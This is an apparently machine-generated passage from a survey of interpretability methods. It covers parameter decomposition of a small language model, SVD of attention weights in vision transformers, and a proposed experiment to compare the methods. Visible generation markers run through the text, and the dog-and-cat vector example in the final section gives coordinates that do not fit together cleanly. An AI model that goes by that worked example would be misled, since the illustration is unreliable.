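- Scaling down the unimportant pieces, in any combination, should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Training checks random combinations and ones that an optimiser has chosen to do the most damage.

The second aim rules out pieces that look unnecessary only because they cancel each other. Two such pieces push the output in opposite directions, so removing both changes nothing, but removing just one changes the output.

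The method splits $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, even though only their product affects attention. The choice of factors is arbitrary, but it doesn't change the direction that a piece reads from the residual stream, so splitting them separately is less of a problem than it seems.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of them. With all the pieces switched on, the decomposed model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the important pieces raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training.

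The pieces were robust to a short attack but not to a longer one. When searching for the most damaging combination of unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, so the supposedly unimportant pieces could still change the output drastically. Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. Singular modes have the same problem when the two signs of a direction have different meanings.

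Christensen and Smith (2025) used an earlier version of the method in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model trained to do induction, and found pieces of GPT-2 Small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball.

### What researchers have tried on vision models

SVD of the weights, the approach of Pan and colleagues and of Gentile and colleagues, is the only one of these with an established record in vision. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* and *SVD-Attention* add measurements from images. The alternatives appear to have been used only on language models:

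| Method | Unit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of the weights | Singular mode | The model's directions are at right angles |
| Contrastive covariance | Subspace for a chosen property | The researcher can name the property and vary it alone |
| Feature pairs | Two learned features | The autoencoder has found the right features |
| Parameter decomposition | Learned matrix of rank one | Each input needs only a few pieces |

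Some groundwork exists for vision. Li and colleagues' same-object probe resembles a query-key score, though it describes what the patch vectors contain rather than what an attention head uses. The features that Kim, Kim and colleagues learned for three vision transformers could be used to expand attention scores.

### A test that could separate them

A useful test would change one property of an image and check which method can reproduce the effect by changing the fewest units. A patch vector containing both the dog and cat features is (1.73, 0). Removing the dog leaves (0.87, −0.5), which changes both singular coordinates but only one feature. Replacing a dog with a cat instead takes the vector from (0.87, 0.5) to (0.87, −0.5), which changes only one singular coordinate but two features. Testing only replacements would therefore favour SVD, while testing only removals would favour the features,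 so the test should include both and check whether the same small set of units accounts for them.

For each method, a researcher could pick the units that best explain a property on one set of images, then, on new images, copy only those units' values from the changed image to the original and let the rest of the model run. Good units would shift attention and the class scores as much as changing the image itself does, without affecting the model's response to other properties. Every method should get the same number of units to choose from, because a larger pool makes a close match easier to find.

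The most important control for SVD is to rotate the singular vectors at random within the subspace they span, and adjust the rest of the decomposition so that the matrix, and therefore the head's computation, stays the same. Only the proposed units then differ. Prisma's four-layer attention-only model for dSprites would be a good place to start, since its images are easy to redraw with one property changed. If the singular vectors did no better there than their rotated copies, labels for individual modes would mean little, even if the subspace as a whole mattered.
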